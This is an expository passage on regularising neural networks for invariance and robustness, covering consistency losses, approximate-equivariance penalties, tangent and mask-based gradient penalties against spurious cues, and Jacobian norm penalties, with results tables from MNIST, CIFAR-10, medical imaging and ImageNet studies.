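In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared learned invariance with built-in invariance. They trained small fully connected networks on 10,000 MNIST digits, leaving out the 9s. One set of networks had to ignore quarter turns, and another had to ignore shifts that wrapped around the image. All the networks saw transformed copies in training, and some also had a penalty on the squared difference between the logits for an image and its copy. This penalty is a consistency loss over whole transformations, since a quarter turn has no tangent vector.

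The researchers also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's prediction. They undid the transformation on each transformed image's map and measured how similar the result was to the original image's map.

| Transformation | Method | Accuracy (%) | Error in logits | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Built-in | 94.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
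| Quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Built-in | 96.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The networks trained with augmentation alone classified rotated digits almost as well as those with built-in invariance, but they used different pixels for different orientations, and their logits changed a great deal. The p(1 − p) factor suggests that the training loss does little to equalise a network's logits once the network classifies every copy confidently.

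Moskalev and colleagues changed the data gradually by blending the digits with pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a little clothing in the blend. Networks with built-in invariance and networks trained with the penalty kept a low invariance error throughout, but a low invariance error did not guarantee useful predictions. The penalty helped networks keep more of their accuracy as the data changed when it targeted shifts, but not when it targeted rotations.

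The penalty also raised the error rate for rotated digits from 6.0 to 12.1 percent. Moskalev and colleagues link this to what they call spectral decay. The largest singular value of the Jacobian was considerably smaller in networks trained with the penalty, so these networks had become less sensitive to input changes in general. This happened even when they divided the penalty by the squared size of the logits, which stops a network from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking all its logits.

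They explain the effect with a linear network Wx and a transformation that turns x into Gx. Gradient descent on the penalty alone shrinks the network's response to the difference x − Gx exponentially and leaves its response to perpendicular directions unchanged, so the largest singular value of W can't grow. This argument doesn't fully explain the experimental results, because one image removes the network's sensitivity to only one direction. With many images, the differences can point in many directions, and a linear network that ignores them all must also ignore every linear combination of them. For example, training on differences along (1, 0) reduces W = (3, 1) to (0, 1), and then training on differences along (0, 1) reduces it to zero.

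A network that responds less to every input change will also have a lower invariance error on clothing images, so the result under changed data is hard to interpret without a comparison with other changes of the same size. Moskalev and colleagues also made the penalty strong enough to bring the similarity of the saliency maps to at least 0.95, and a weaker penalty might reduce accuracy less. They tested only small networks, and larger ones may be better able to satisfy the penalty while staying accurate.

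A penalty on a hidden layer may also fail to remove the transformation's effect. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) argues that an encoder trained this way only shrinks the differences between transformed copies of an input. If the encoder shrinks a difference to a hundredth of its size, a later layer can recover it by multiplying by 100.

### Approximate symmetry, 2023 to 2026

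Recent work often aims for partial invariance or equivariance. In *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, Berndt and Stühmer (2026) note a shift back to architectures without built-in symmetry, which can be faster on current hardware and easier to train. Their most prominent example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures and relies on data augmentation instead.

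Their own penalty acts on the weights. For each linear layer, they average the weight matrix over all the transformations in the group, which gives the nearest equivariant matrix, then subtract this average from the original matrix and penalise the remainder. Suppose a layer computes 3x1 + x2 and should ignore a swap of its two inputs. Averaging its weights, (3, 1), with the swapped weights, (1, 3), gives (2, 2), so the remainder is (1, −1). The penalty shrinks the remainder and leaves the average unchanged. The largest change that any transformation in the group can cause, measured as a norm over inputs, is between one and two times the size of the remainder. In this example, the swap changes the weights by (2, −2), which is twice the remainder.

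Unlike Tangent Prop, this penalty does not depend on the training images, and it covers both large and small transformations. But one must specify how every hidden layer should transform, and the bound for a whole network requires equivariant activation functions. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a strong enough penalty of this kind makes training with augmentation converge to an equivariant network.

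Berndt and Stühmer tested their method on networks that remove the streaks metal implants cause in CT scans. One network, ACDNet, took 1,108 seconds per pass through the training data without a penalty, 1,202 with theirs, and 2,011 with a penalty that compared outputs for randomly rotated scans. The rotation-based penalty also doubled memory use. Their penalty raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the restored scans from 42.08 to 42.68 for ACDNet, but lowered it from 42.36 to 41.88 for another network, OSCNet. Making ACDNet's layers exactly equivariant after training reduced its ratio to 23.63, so the trained network had relied heavily on the part of its weights that broke the symmetry.

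Exact symmetry can be harmful, as Berndt and Stühmer found in tests on three-dimensional medical images. When identifying organs, an ordinary convolutional network was right 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for one with built-in rotation equivariance and 93.3 percent for one trained with the penalty. They suggest that the built-in symmetry prevented the network from telling left from right. On a synapse task, where orientation seems to matter less, built-in equivariance helped, and the penalty helped more.

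The strength of the constraint can change during training. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method that added a non-equivariant part to the network, penalised Lie derivatives, and gradually reduced the added part to zero. The results depended strongly on the speed of this reduction, and the finished network was exactly equivariant even if the data were not. The 2025 method treats equivariance as a constraint on the optimisation and lets the network keep some of the non-equivariant part.

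*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) restricts the weights directly, using the singular value decomposition of the generator G. For a single linear output θ · x, the response to the transformation is θᵀGx. If θ is a combination of only those output-side singular vectors of G whose singular values are at most b, the size of this response is at most b times the product of the lengths of θ and x. Setting b to zero gives exact invariance, and raising it loosens the restriction on θ. The paper proves a bound on the invariance error of such layers.

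All these methods start from a transformation group that someone believes is at least roughly right. Otto and colleagues address the case where only some of the candidate symmetries hold. They use the linear map that takes each candidate generator to the network's Lie derivative along it. The generators that this map sends to zero are the network's symmetries, and training penalises the sum of the map's singular values. Singular values of 3 and 4 have the same sum of squares as 0 and 5, but their sum is 7 instead of 5. The penalty therefore favours a network that keeps one symmetry exactly and breaks the other over one that breaks both.

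## What if the direction to ignore has no formula?

A Jacobian penalty can be computed from a direction at each training input, without a formula for the transformation behind that direction. This matters because nobody can write a formula for all the harmless ways to vary a handwritten 7, or for swapping a word in a news story for a similar one. Researchers have instead learned directions from the data, asked people to mark the irrelevant parts of each input, or looked for a direction inside the network that corresponds to an unwanted cue. Any of these methods can give a wrong direction, and even with the right one, a network can have a low penalty and still use the cue.

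### Directions learned from the data

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, trained autoencoders with a penalty on the encoder's own Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the hidden units h with respect to the input x. The loss for each input is

reconstruction error + λ‖∂h/∂x‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. Their hidden units are sigmoids of weighted sums, so the derivative of unit i with respect to input j is hi(1 − hi)Wij, and computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reconstruction error.

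By itself, the penalty would make the hidden units constant. The reconstruction error prevents this, because the decoder can't reconstruct two similar training images differently unless the hidden units respond to the difference between them. The encoder therefore stays sensitive mainly to directions in which the training data vary. Because the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the hidden values in the encoder and enlarging them again in the decoder.

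A linear example shows the balance. Suppose x1 has variance 1 in the data and x2 has variance 0.01, both with mean zero. The hidden units are ax1 and bx2, and the decoder multiplies them by a and b again, so the reconstruction is (a²x1, b²x2). The average loss is

(1 − a²)² + 0.01(1 − b²)² + λ(a² + b²).

For λ = 0.2, the minimum is at a² = 0.9 and b = 0. The encoder keeps most of its sensitivity to x1 but none to x2. It ignores x2 only because x2 varies little, even though x2 could determine the class.

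On small grey photographs, the singular values of the contractive encoder's Jacobian decreased faster than those of other autoencoders, so it responded strongly to fewer directions. Part of the contraction came from saturation, since about 86 percent of its hidden units were close to 0 or 1 on a typical digit. When Rifai and colleagues initialized an MNIST classifier with the encoder's weights, its test error was 1.14 percent, compared with 1.78 percent when they used weights from an autoencoder without a penalty.

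### The manifold tangent classifier

The directions that the autoencoder preserves include many that a classifier should ignore, such as small shifts of a digit. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011), in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, use them in place of the tangent vectors that Simard and colleagues had computed from known transformations. A manifold here is a curved surface of low dimension near which the data lie, and its tangents at a point are the directions along the surface. The method has three steps:

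1. Train a stack of contractive autoencoders without labels. An extra term penalises the difference between the Jacobian at each input and at noisy copies of it, so that the tangents change slowly.
2. At each training input, compute the Jacobian of the top hidden layer with respect to the input and keep the singular vectors with the largest singular values.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on the labels, with the added penalty Σ‖Ju‖², where J is now the classifier's Jacobian and u runs over the stored vectors.

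On MNIST, the learned tangents mostly resembled small shifts and rotations, although nobody had supplied these transformations. For news stories represented by word counts, the tangents corresponded to adding or removing related words.

The table gives the percentage of MNIST test digits that each network misclassified. The autoencoders always saw the full training set without labels.

| Network | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels | All labels |
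|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.81 | 10.70 | 6.04 | 1.60 |
| Convolutional | 22.98 | 6.45 | 3.35 | 0.95 |
| Started from contractive autoencoders | 13.47 | 4.77 | 3.22 | 1.04 |
| The same, with the tangent penalty | 12.03 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 0.81 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the penalty, which removed between a tenth and a quarter of the errors. With 100 labels, the starting weights helped far more than the penalty did. With all the labels, the network with the penalty outperformed a basic convolutional network, which has built-in knowledge about images.

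### Tangents from an image generator

Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to find tangents. In a GAN, a generator g learns to turn a short random vector z into a realistic image, while a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Each column of the generator's Jacobian is the direction in which the generated image moves as one entry of z changes, so the columns are tangent to the surface of images the generator can produce.

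To find the tangents at a real image, one needs the z that produces it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained an encoder h to invert the generator. At first, the image rebuilt from h(x) often belonged to a different class from x, so its tangents described the wrong kind of object. They reduced this problem by also training the discriminator to reject h(x) paired with the rebuilt image.

They then took the tangents from the encoder's Jacobian, which requires less computation than the generator's. They argue that if h(g(z)) = z, the rows of the encoder's Jacobian span the same directions as the columns of the generator's, but this does not follow. For example, if g(z) = (z, 0) and h(x) = x1 + 5x2, then h inverts g exactly, but the generator's tangent is (1, 0) and the encoder's gradient is (1, 5). The condition does not constrain how the encoder responds to directions off the surface. A contractive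 autoencoder's penalty shrinks that response, but this encoder had no such penalty. In their pictures, the tangents from the encoder and the generator looked different, though both traced the outlines of objects.

The discriminator also served as the classifier. The table shows its percentage of errors with a penalty on ten learned tangents, on the whole Jacobian, or on both.

| Penalty | SVHN, 500 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
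|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 8.1 | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| All directions | 10.3 | 4.7 | 20.9 | 16.8 |
| Learned tangents | 5.9 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 17.0 |
| Both | 4.9 | 4.4 | 19.5 | 16.2 |

The learned tangents clearly did better than the uniform penalty only on SVHN with 500 labels. In the other columns, the two differ by less than the typical run-to-run variation. Kumar and colleagues attribute the small gains on CIFAR-10 to an encoder that inverted the generator poorly. A rival method reached 12.2 percent on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels using hand-chosen augmentation, which included mirror images that no tangent can represent.

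### When should moving along the data leave the class unchanged?

Both methods assume that different classes lie on separate surfaces with little data between them. A classifier can then be constant on each surface and change in the gap. Ghosh and Thiery describe the constraint as spreading the known labels along each surface to the unlabelled examples.

Suppose the class depends on the sign of x1, and the data also vary most along x1. If the data form two clusters, around −1 and 1, the classifier can be flat within each cluster and change between them, so it can satisfy the penalty and still classify correctly. If the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the penalty also applies at the boundary, where the classifier has to change. Hand X-rays sorted into age ranges are like this, because a child's bones change gradually. A penalty on the main direction of variation would then remove the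 information the task requires.

Rifai and colleagues checked the assumption by looking at pictures of the tangents, and judged that most preserved the class. Having people label images moved some distance along each tangent would give stronger evidence. Ghosh and Thiery add that the surface is hard to learn, and that when data are scarce, domain-specific augmentation often works much better than a Jacobian penalty.

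### Regions that people mark as irrelevant

Learned tangents can't remove a misleading cue that is perfectly correlated with the class, because the data contain nothing to show that the cue is misleading. A person can supply this information. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask A for each training example, with 1 for every input value that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. They add to the ordinary loss the penalty

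λ Σd (Ad ∂/∂xd Σk log pk)²,

where d runs over the input values, k over the classes, and pk is the probability of class k. They also add a small penalty on the size of the weights.

The logarithm keeps the penalty effective when predictions are confident. With two classes, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is the derivative of the difference between the logits multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.999 this factor is close to −1, while the derivative of p itself would be almost zero. But the factor is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty has no effect there, however sensitive the logits are.

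In their Decoy MNIST dataset, each digit has a grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit's class in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6 percent of the training digits correctly but only 55 percent of the test digits. When a mask marked the squares as pixels to ignore, training with the penalty raised test accuracy to about 96 percent, which matches the same network's accuracy on normal MNIST.

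A second dataset combined breast cancer records with four measurements of iris flowers, arranged so that the flower species matched the diagnosis. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92 to 81 percent. Networks trained with the penalty were almost equally accurate with and without those measurements.

The penalty works the same way whether or not the mask is right. Ross and colleagues trained networks on small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. Without a mask, the networks always learned the rule about the corner pixels. When a mask marked the corners as pixels to ignore, they learned the other rule. The same mask would have kept them from learning the corner rule even if that had been the correct one.

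The penalty strength λ is also hard to choose, because the validation data usually contain the same misleading cue, so a network that uses it scores better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are of similar size. In their tests, much larger values reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

When no masks are available, one method is to train a network, mask the inputs to which it is most sensitive, and train another. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached normal accuracy. A person still has to decide which network relies on the right inputs.

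### Flat at every training example

The penalty acts only at the training examples. Suppose a cue c is 0 for one class and 1 for the other throughout training, and a network computes 3c² − 2c³. The slope is 6c(1 − c), which is zero at both training values, so the penalty is zero. But the output still rises from 0 to 1 as c does, so the network classifies by the cue alone. A network could avoid the penalty in the same way on Decoy MNIST, because the squares have only ten shades in training.

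*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows this behaviour in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. With the gradient penalty, the class boundary was parallel to the irrelevant axis near every training point but curved elsewhere. A strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary, but such a penalty also smooths the network's response to useful inputs.

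They compared the gradient penalty with training on the most damaging changes to the masked region, which tests the network at a distance from each example. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-classified group in each dataset. In their harder version of Decoy-MNIST, a misleading cue fills half the image. In the plant images, the background reveals whether the leaf is healthy, and the test replaces it with a uniform colour. In ISIC, a collection of skin images, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them.

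| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Damaging changes to the masked region | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty reduced dependence on the cue in all three datasets but did not remove it. On ISIC, it raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 percent but lowered accuracy on cancerous ones from 79.6 to 63.2 percent.

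Measurements on Decoy-MNIST help explain this. Heo and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with a method that bounds the effect of every change to the masked region. The median gradient on the masked half was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with the bounding method. But the ratio of that gradient to the gradient on the digit was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the bounding method. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to everything, including the digit.

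Perturbing the masked region works less well when many pixels carry the same cue. If the network averages 390 such pixels, independent noise on them largely cancels, and the average is still a reliable cue. In Heo and colleagues' linear model, the weight on the one genuine input is K/(K + D), where D is the number of cue pixels and K measures how precise the genuine input is. For K = 10, the weight falls from 0.91 with one cue pixel to 0.025 with 390. This may be why combining the two methods helped so much on Decoy-MNIST.

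*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) instead penalises the largest masked gradient found within a chosen distance of the example when only the masked inputs are changed. In the example above, a search from c = 0 that reached 0.5 would find a slope of 1.5. Keeping the gradient small throughout the region also limits the effect of finite changes to the masked inputs.

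Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues sample random points, search by gradient steps, or compute a guaranteed upper bound. On the original kind of Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 22.4 percent with ordinary training, 85.4 percent with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 94.7 percent with the guaranteed bound. On the plant images, the figures were 52.5, 64.8 and 82.3 percent, although the penalty's result varied by about 20 points between runs. The bound also remained effective when most Decoy MNIST examples had no mask, while the penalty's performance deteriorated quickly. Ghitu and colleagues report no results for the bound on their largest image dataset or on film reviews, where they used random sampling and gradient search.

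*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites a finding by Dimanov and others that many standard explanation methods can be made to report less importance for a protected attribute without substantially changing the model's output. Tests that change the cue itself, such as those with random squares and uniform backgrounds, avoid this problem.

Correct masks may not be enough either. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to ignore distracting features outside the regions that experts had marked. The networks generalised better when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement was not closely related to how well their sensitivity matched the experts' regions. The researchers suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by something in a particular part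 of the image.

### Directions for a concept inside the network

Brightness is a cue without a location, and a mask for it would cover the whole image. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, look for such cues in an internal layer. Let a(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let t be 1 if the image contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. They estimate the cue's direction as

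h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where the bars denote averages. This is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the cue. They then train the later layers with the penalty (∇a f · h)², which is the squared derivative of the output f along h. They freeze the layers up to a(x), because changing those would move the cue's direction.

A common alternative is to train a linear classifier to detect the cue and use its weights as the direction, but this can differ from the direction in which the cue moves the activations. Suppose two units have activations a1 = t + n and a2 = n, where t is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and n is random noise shared by both units. The best detector subtracts a2 from a1, which gives the direction (1, −1), but adding the cue moves the activations along (1, 0). The output a1 + a2 has zero derivative along (1, −1), so a penalty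 on that derivative would not reduce its dependence on the cue. The same penalty would also penalise the output a2, which does not depend on the cue.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the directions by adding a cue to images and recording how the activations changed. In VGG-16, their estimated direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions from linear classifiers stayed below 0.6. The correction also worked best with their estimate.

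A difference between averages can still mix the cue with the class. If the cue moves activations along (1, 0), the class moves them along (0, 1), and every image with the cue belongs to that class, the estimate is (1, 1). The penalty then discourages the output a2, which uses only the genuine evidence, but permits a2 − a1, which counts the cue as evidence against the class. Comparing images of the same class avoids this error.

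The next table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images without and with each cue. The cues were increased brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate age, a message hidden in the lowest bits of skin images' pixel values, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and a collar in portraits that the network sorted by hair colour.

| Training | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
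| Uncorrected | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Penalty on masked pixels | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| Penalty along the concept direction | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

The concept penalty almost eliminated the effect of brightness, while the pixel penalty did not reduce it. The concept penalty also added less to VGG-16's training time, about 20 percent compared with 73 percent for the pixel penalty.

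For the hidden message, a gap of 17 points remained, even though a common measure of sensitivity fell from 0.84 to 0.49, where 0.5 is supposed to mean no consistent effect. The measure is the share of images with the cue for which the derivative along h is positive. It counts only signs, so a network with derivatives of 5 on half of these images and −5 on the rest would also score 0.5. The cue may also act through directions other than h, or over longer distances than a derivative captures. A small part of the gap could come from the faint detail that the message overwrites.

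The correction sometimes also removed useful information. In EfficientNet-B0, it raised accuracy on portraits with collars from 58.3 to 77.6 percent but lowered it on the others from 96.6 to 92.0 percent. Dreyer and colleagues expect some such loss because related concepts can share directions with the cue.

Applying the penalty to only one class can limit the damage. The timestamp was a misleading cue for the tench, a kind of fish, but similar features help a network recognise a digital clock. Accuracy fell for clocks and other classes that rely on such features when Dreyer and colleagues penalised the derivative of every class's output, but not when they penalised only the output for the tench.

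## What happens when sensitivity is penalised in every direction?

Training can penalise the network's sensitivity to every input change, without choosing particular directions. Like input noise, this penalty also discourages sensitivity to changes that should alter the answer.

### Double backpropagation

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) traces such penalties back to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 and 1992 to help networks generalise. Their method takes the gradient of the loss E with respect to the input and adds its squared length to E. By the chain rule, this gradient is Jᵀm, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and m lists the derivatives of E with respect to the logits. One backward pass computes the gradient, and a second differentiates through the first so that training can reduce the gradient's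 length.

The penalty therefore covers only one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. For the usual classification loss, the weights are all close to zero once the network is confident and correct. Suppose two classes have logits with gradients g and −g. When the correct class has probability 0.999, the gradient of the loss is −0.002g and the penalty is 0.000004‖g‖², although the squared Frobenius norm of J is 2‖g‖². Loss IBP, from the comparison by Demyanov and colleagues, has the same weakness.

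### Estimating the norm of the whole Jacobian

A penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian does not fade as the network becomes more confident. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio proposed this penalty in 2014 as a defence against adversarial changes, but found that it required too much computation and penalised each layer's Jacobian instead. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used the full penalty, which takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet.

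Hoffman and colleagues need only one pass, in a random output direction. Varga and others had used the same estimate in 2017, but with less analysis and without testing robustness. Let v be a random unit vector in the space of the C logits, with every direction equally likely. Its squared entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/C. The product of two different entries averages zero, because flipping the sign of one entry gives an equally likely vector. The average of vvᵀ is therefore the identity matrix divided by C, and

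average of ‖vᵀJ‖² = average of vᵀJJᵀv = trace(JJᵀ)/C = ‖J‖²/C,

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying ‖vᵀJ‖² by C gives an estimate that is right on average.

For example, if C is 2 and the singular values are 3 and 4, the true value is 25 and the estimate lies between 18 and 32. If they are 5 and 0, the true value is still 25, but the estimate lies between 0 and 50. Hoffman and colleagues show that the estimate's standard deviation is at most √(2(C − 1)/(C + 2)) times the true value, or 1.22 times for ten classes. Averaging over 100 images with similar norms reduces this to about 0.12 times.

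The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of images to get the logits z.
2. For each image, draw C numbers from a normal distribution and scale them to a unit vector v.
3. Run backward from v · z to the pixels, which gives vᵀJ.
4. Multiply its squared length by C and average over the batch.
5. Add λ/2 times this average to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength, and backpropagate through all the steps to update the weights.

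Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small convolutional network on MNIST, and about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, estimating the penalty from one random direction per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as calculating it exactly.

### Accuracy and robustness

Hoffman and colleagues compared the penalty with two standard ways to reduce overfitting: a penalty on the squared weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives test accuracy in percent and the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on test images, averaged over five runs of a small convolutional network for each dataset.

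| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight penalty | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The Jacobian penalty cut the Jacobian's norm roughly 30-fold on both datasets. It also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had not tuned its strength. Dropout gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also the largest norm, so a network can generalise well without a small Jacobian. On USPS, a different collection of digits, the network trained on MNIST scored 81.3 percent with the Jacobian penalty and 80.4 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error.

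A small Jacobian norm doesn't guarantee robustness, since dividing every logit by 10 also divides the norm by 10 without moving the boundaries between classes. Adversarial attacks are a better test because they measure how much an image must change before the predicted class changes.

On MNIST, the penalised network withstood random noise better than the networks with other regularisers. It also withstood two adversarial attacks better than an adversarially trained network. Projected gradient descent takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network. But the adversarial training used single-step changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty beats adversarial training that uses changes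 as large as those in the attack.

Stronger penalties generally made networks more robust but less accurate. Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty could typically double how far an input must be moved to fool a network, without much loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, where they ran each penalty strength once, the penalty helped against attacks but not visibly against random noise. They had not carefully tuned the Carlini-Wagner attack, which failed on some images for ResNet-18, so a better attack might have found smaller changes that worked.

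In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits, combining the Frobenius penalty with adversarial training. With weak penalties, the Jacobian's norm still grew during training. Strong penalties drove the norm to zero, and accuracy collapsed. Near an image x, a ReLU network computes Jx + b, so if J is zero, the gaps between the logits must come from b alone. This network also had a penalty on its weights, which keeps b, and therefore those gaps, small.

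The same penalty helped a great deal in other settings, where networks fit their training data early but start to do well on new data only much later, a pattern called grokking. In ten runs on a subset of MNIST, the penalty cut the average time to do well on new data from 2,070 passes through the training data to 329. In a task where the label depended on three bits of a 40-bit string, it cut the time from 2,000 passes to 101.

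Walker and colleagues explain this using a network without biases, for which f(x) = Jx. As in a linear model, the ordinary loss does not discourage sensitivity perpendicular to x, but the penalty removes it. The MNIST network started with weights four times their usual size, so it probably had much more of this leftover sensitivity than an ordinary network would.

Walker and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on tabular data too. They changed the starting point of the kernel machine that Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed, so that its gradients aligned better with the data. Average accuracy fell from 84.9 to 83.2 percent, while the share of correct predictions that an attack could overturn fell from 71.6 to 68.3 percent.

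### Which singular values shrink?

Penalties that treat every input direction alike can still affect large and small singular values differently. Suppose the matrix of a linear network that best fits the data has singular values 5, 1 and 0.5, and any other matrix adds an error of half its squared Frobenius distance from the best one. The table shows the singular values that minimise this error plus each penalty.

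| Penalty | Resulting singular values |
|---|---|
| None | 5, 1, 0.5 |
| Half the sum of the squares | 2.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| The largest singular value | 4, 1, 0.5 |
| The sum of the singular values | 4, 0, 0 |

The Frobenius penalty shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, so none reaches zero. A penalty on the largest singular value does not shrink the others. A penalty on their sum, the nuclear norm, subtracts the same amount from each, stopping at zero. This removes the weak directions and keeps a few strong ones, though it shrinks those too.

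The largest singular value limits how fast the output can change in any direction. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* aims to reduce it but penalises the Frobenius norm instead, because that takes less computation. With ten outputs, the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the largest singular value.

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) penalises the largest singular value of each weight matrix rather than that of the Jacobian. For a ReLU network, the product of these values is an upper bound on the Jacobian's largest singular value, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave the inputs unchanged, so the Jacobian's largest singular value is 1, while the bound is 100.

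Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, penalise the largest singular value of the Jacobian itself. They multiply a random vector by J, scale the result to unit length and multiply it by Jᵀ. The length of the final vector estimates the largest singular value. For singular values 5 and 1 and a starting vector halfway between the two singular vectors, one round gives an estimate of 4.91. They report better generalisation than with earlier penalties on the largest singular value, but warn that some earlier reasoning about how well Jacobian penalties protect against attacks can be misleading.

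The nuclear norm is harder to compute. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, calculate that storing the Jacobian of a denoiser for 1,024 × 1,024 colour images would take nearly 40 terabytes. Their solution starts from the known result that the nuclear norm of A is the smallest possible value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) among all pairs of matrices with UVᵀ = A. If A is the number 4, splitting it into 2 × 2 gives the minimum, ½(4 + 4) = 4, while 4 × 1 gives 8.5.

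For a function f(x) = g(h(x)), such as a network cut into two parts, penalising half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the two parts' Jacobians gives the same minimum as penalising the nuclear norm of the Jacobian of f. Adding a little noise to each part's input and measuring how far its output moves gives an estimate of its Frobenius norm, so the penalty needs only one extra run of each part. The proof concerns the minimum over all smooth functions, which a network of fixed size may not reach.

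Scarvelis and Solomon used the penalty to train a denoiser without any clean images. At the lower of two noise levels, its signal-to-noise ratio on ImageNet was 23.10 decibels, compared with 23.37 for a denoiser trained on clean images and 21.26 for a classical method. For the one image they examined, the singular values of their denoiser's Jacobian fell off faster than those of the denoiser trained on clean images. They did not test whether the penalty makes classifiers more robust.

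In Walker and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, the Frobenius penalty with one random direction produced more robust classifiers than the nuclear norm penalty. The Frobenius penalty can also leave a network sensitive in only one direction at each image. Walker and colleagues prove that if a network can change its loss on each training image separately, and the squared norm of J plus that of b is limited at each image, the best Jacobian there has only one non-zero singular value. This is because the loss at an image x depends on J only through Jx, so any sensitivity perpendicular to x counts towards the limit without reducing the loss. In the table's example, by contrast, fitting the data required sensitivity in three directions.

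### Why the task loss keeps a predictive nuisance

Sensitivity perpendicular to the training inputs survives because the loss ignores it. A nuisance that helps predict the labels is different, because the loss rewards sensitivity to it. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, proves this for a simple model. In one dimension, the label is

y = s + ρn + noise,

where the signal s and the nuisance n are independent normal variables with variance 1. An encoder φ turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder turns that into a prediction. The proof assumes unlimited data, squared error, a network able to represent the best predictor, and a decoder whose output changes by at most L per unit change in the representation.

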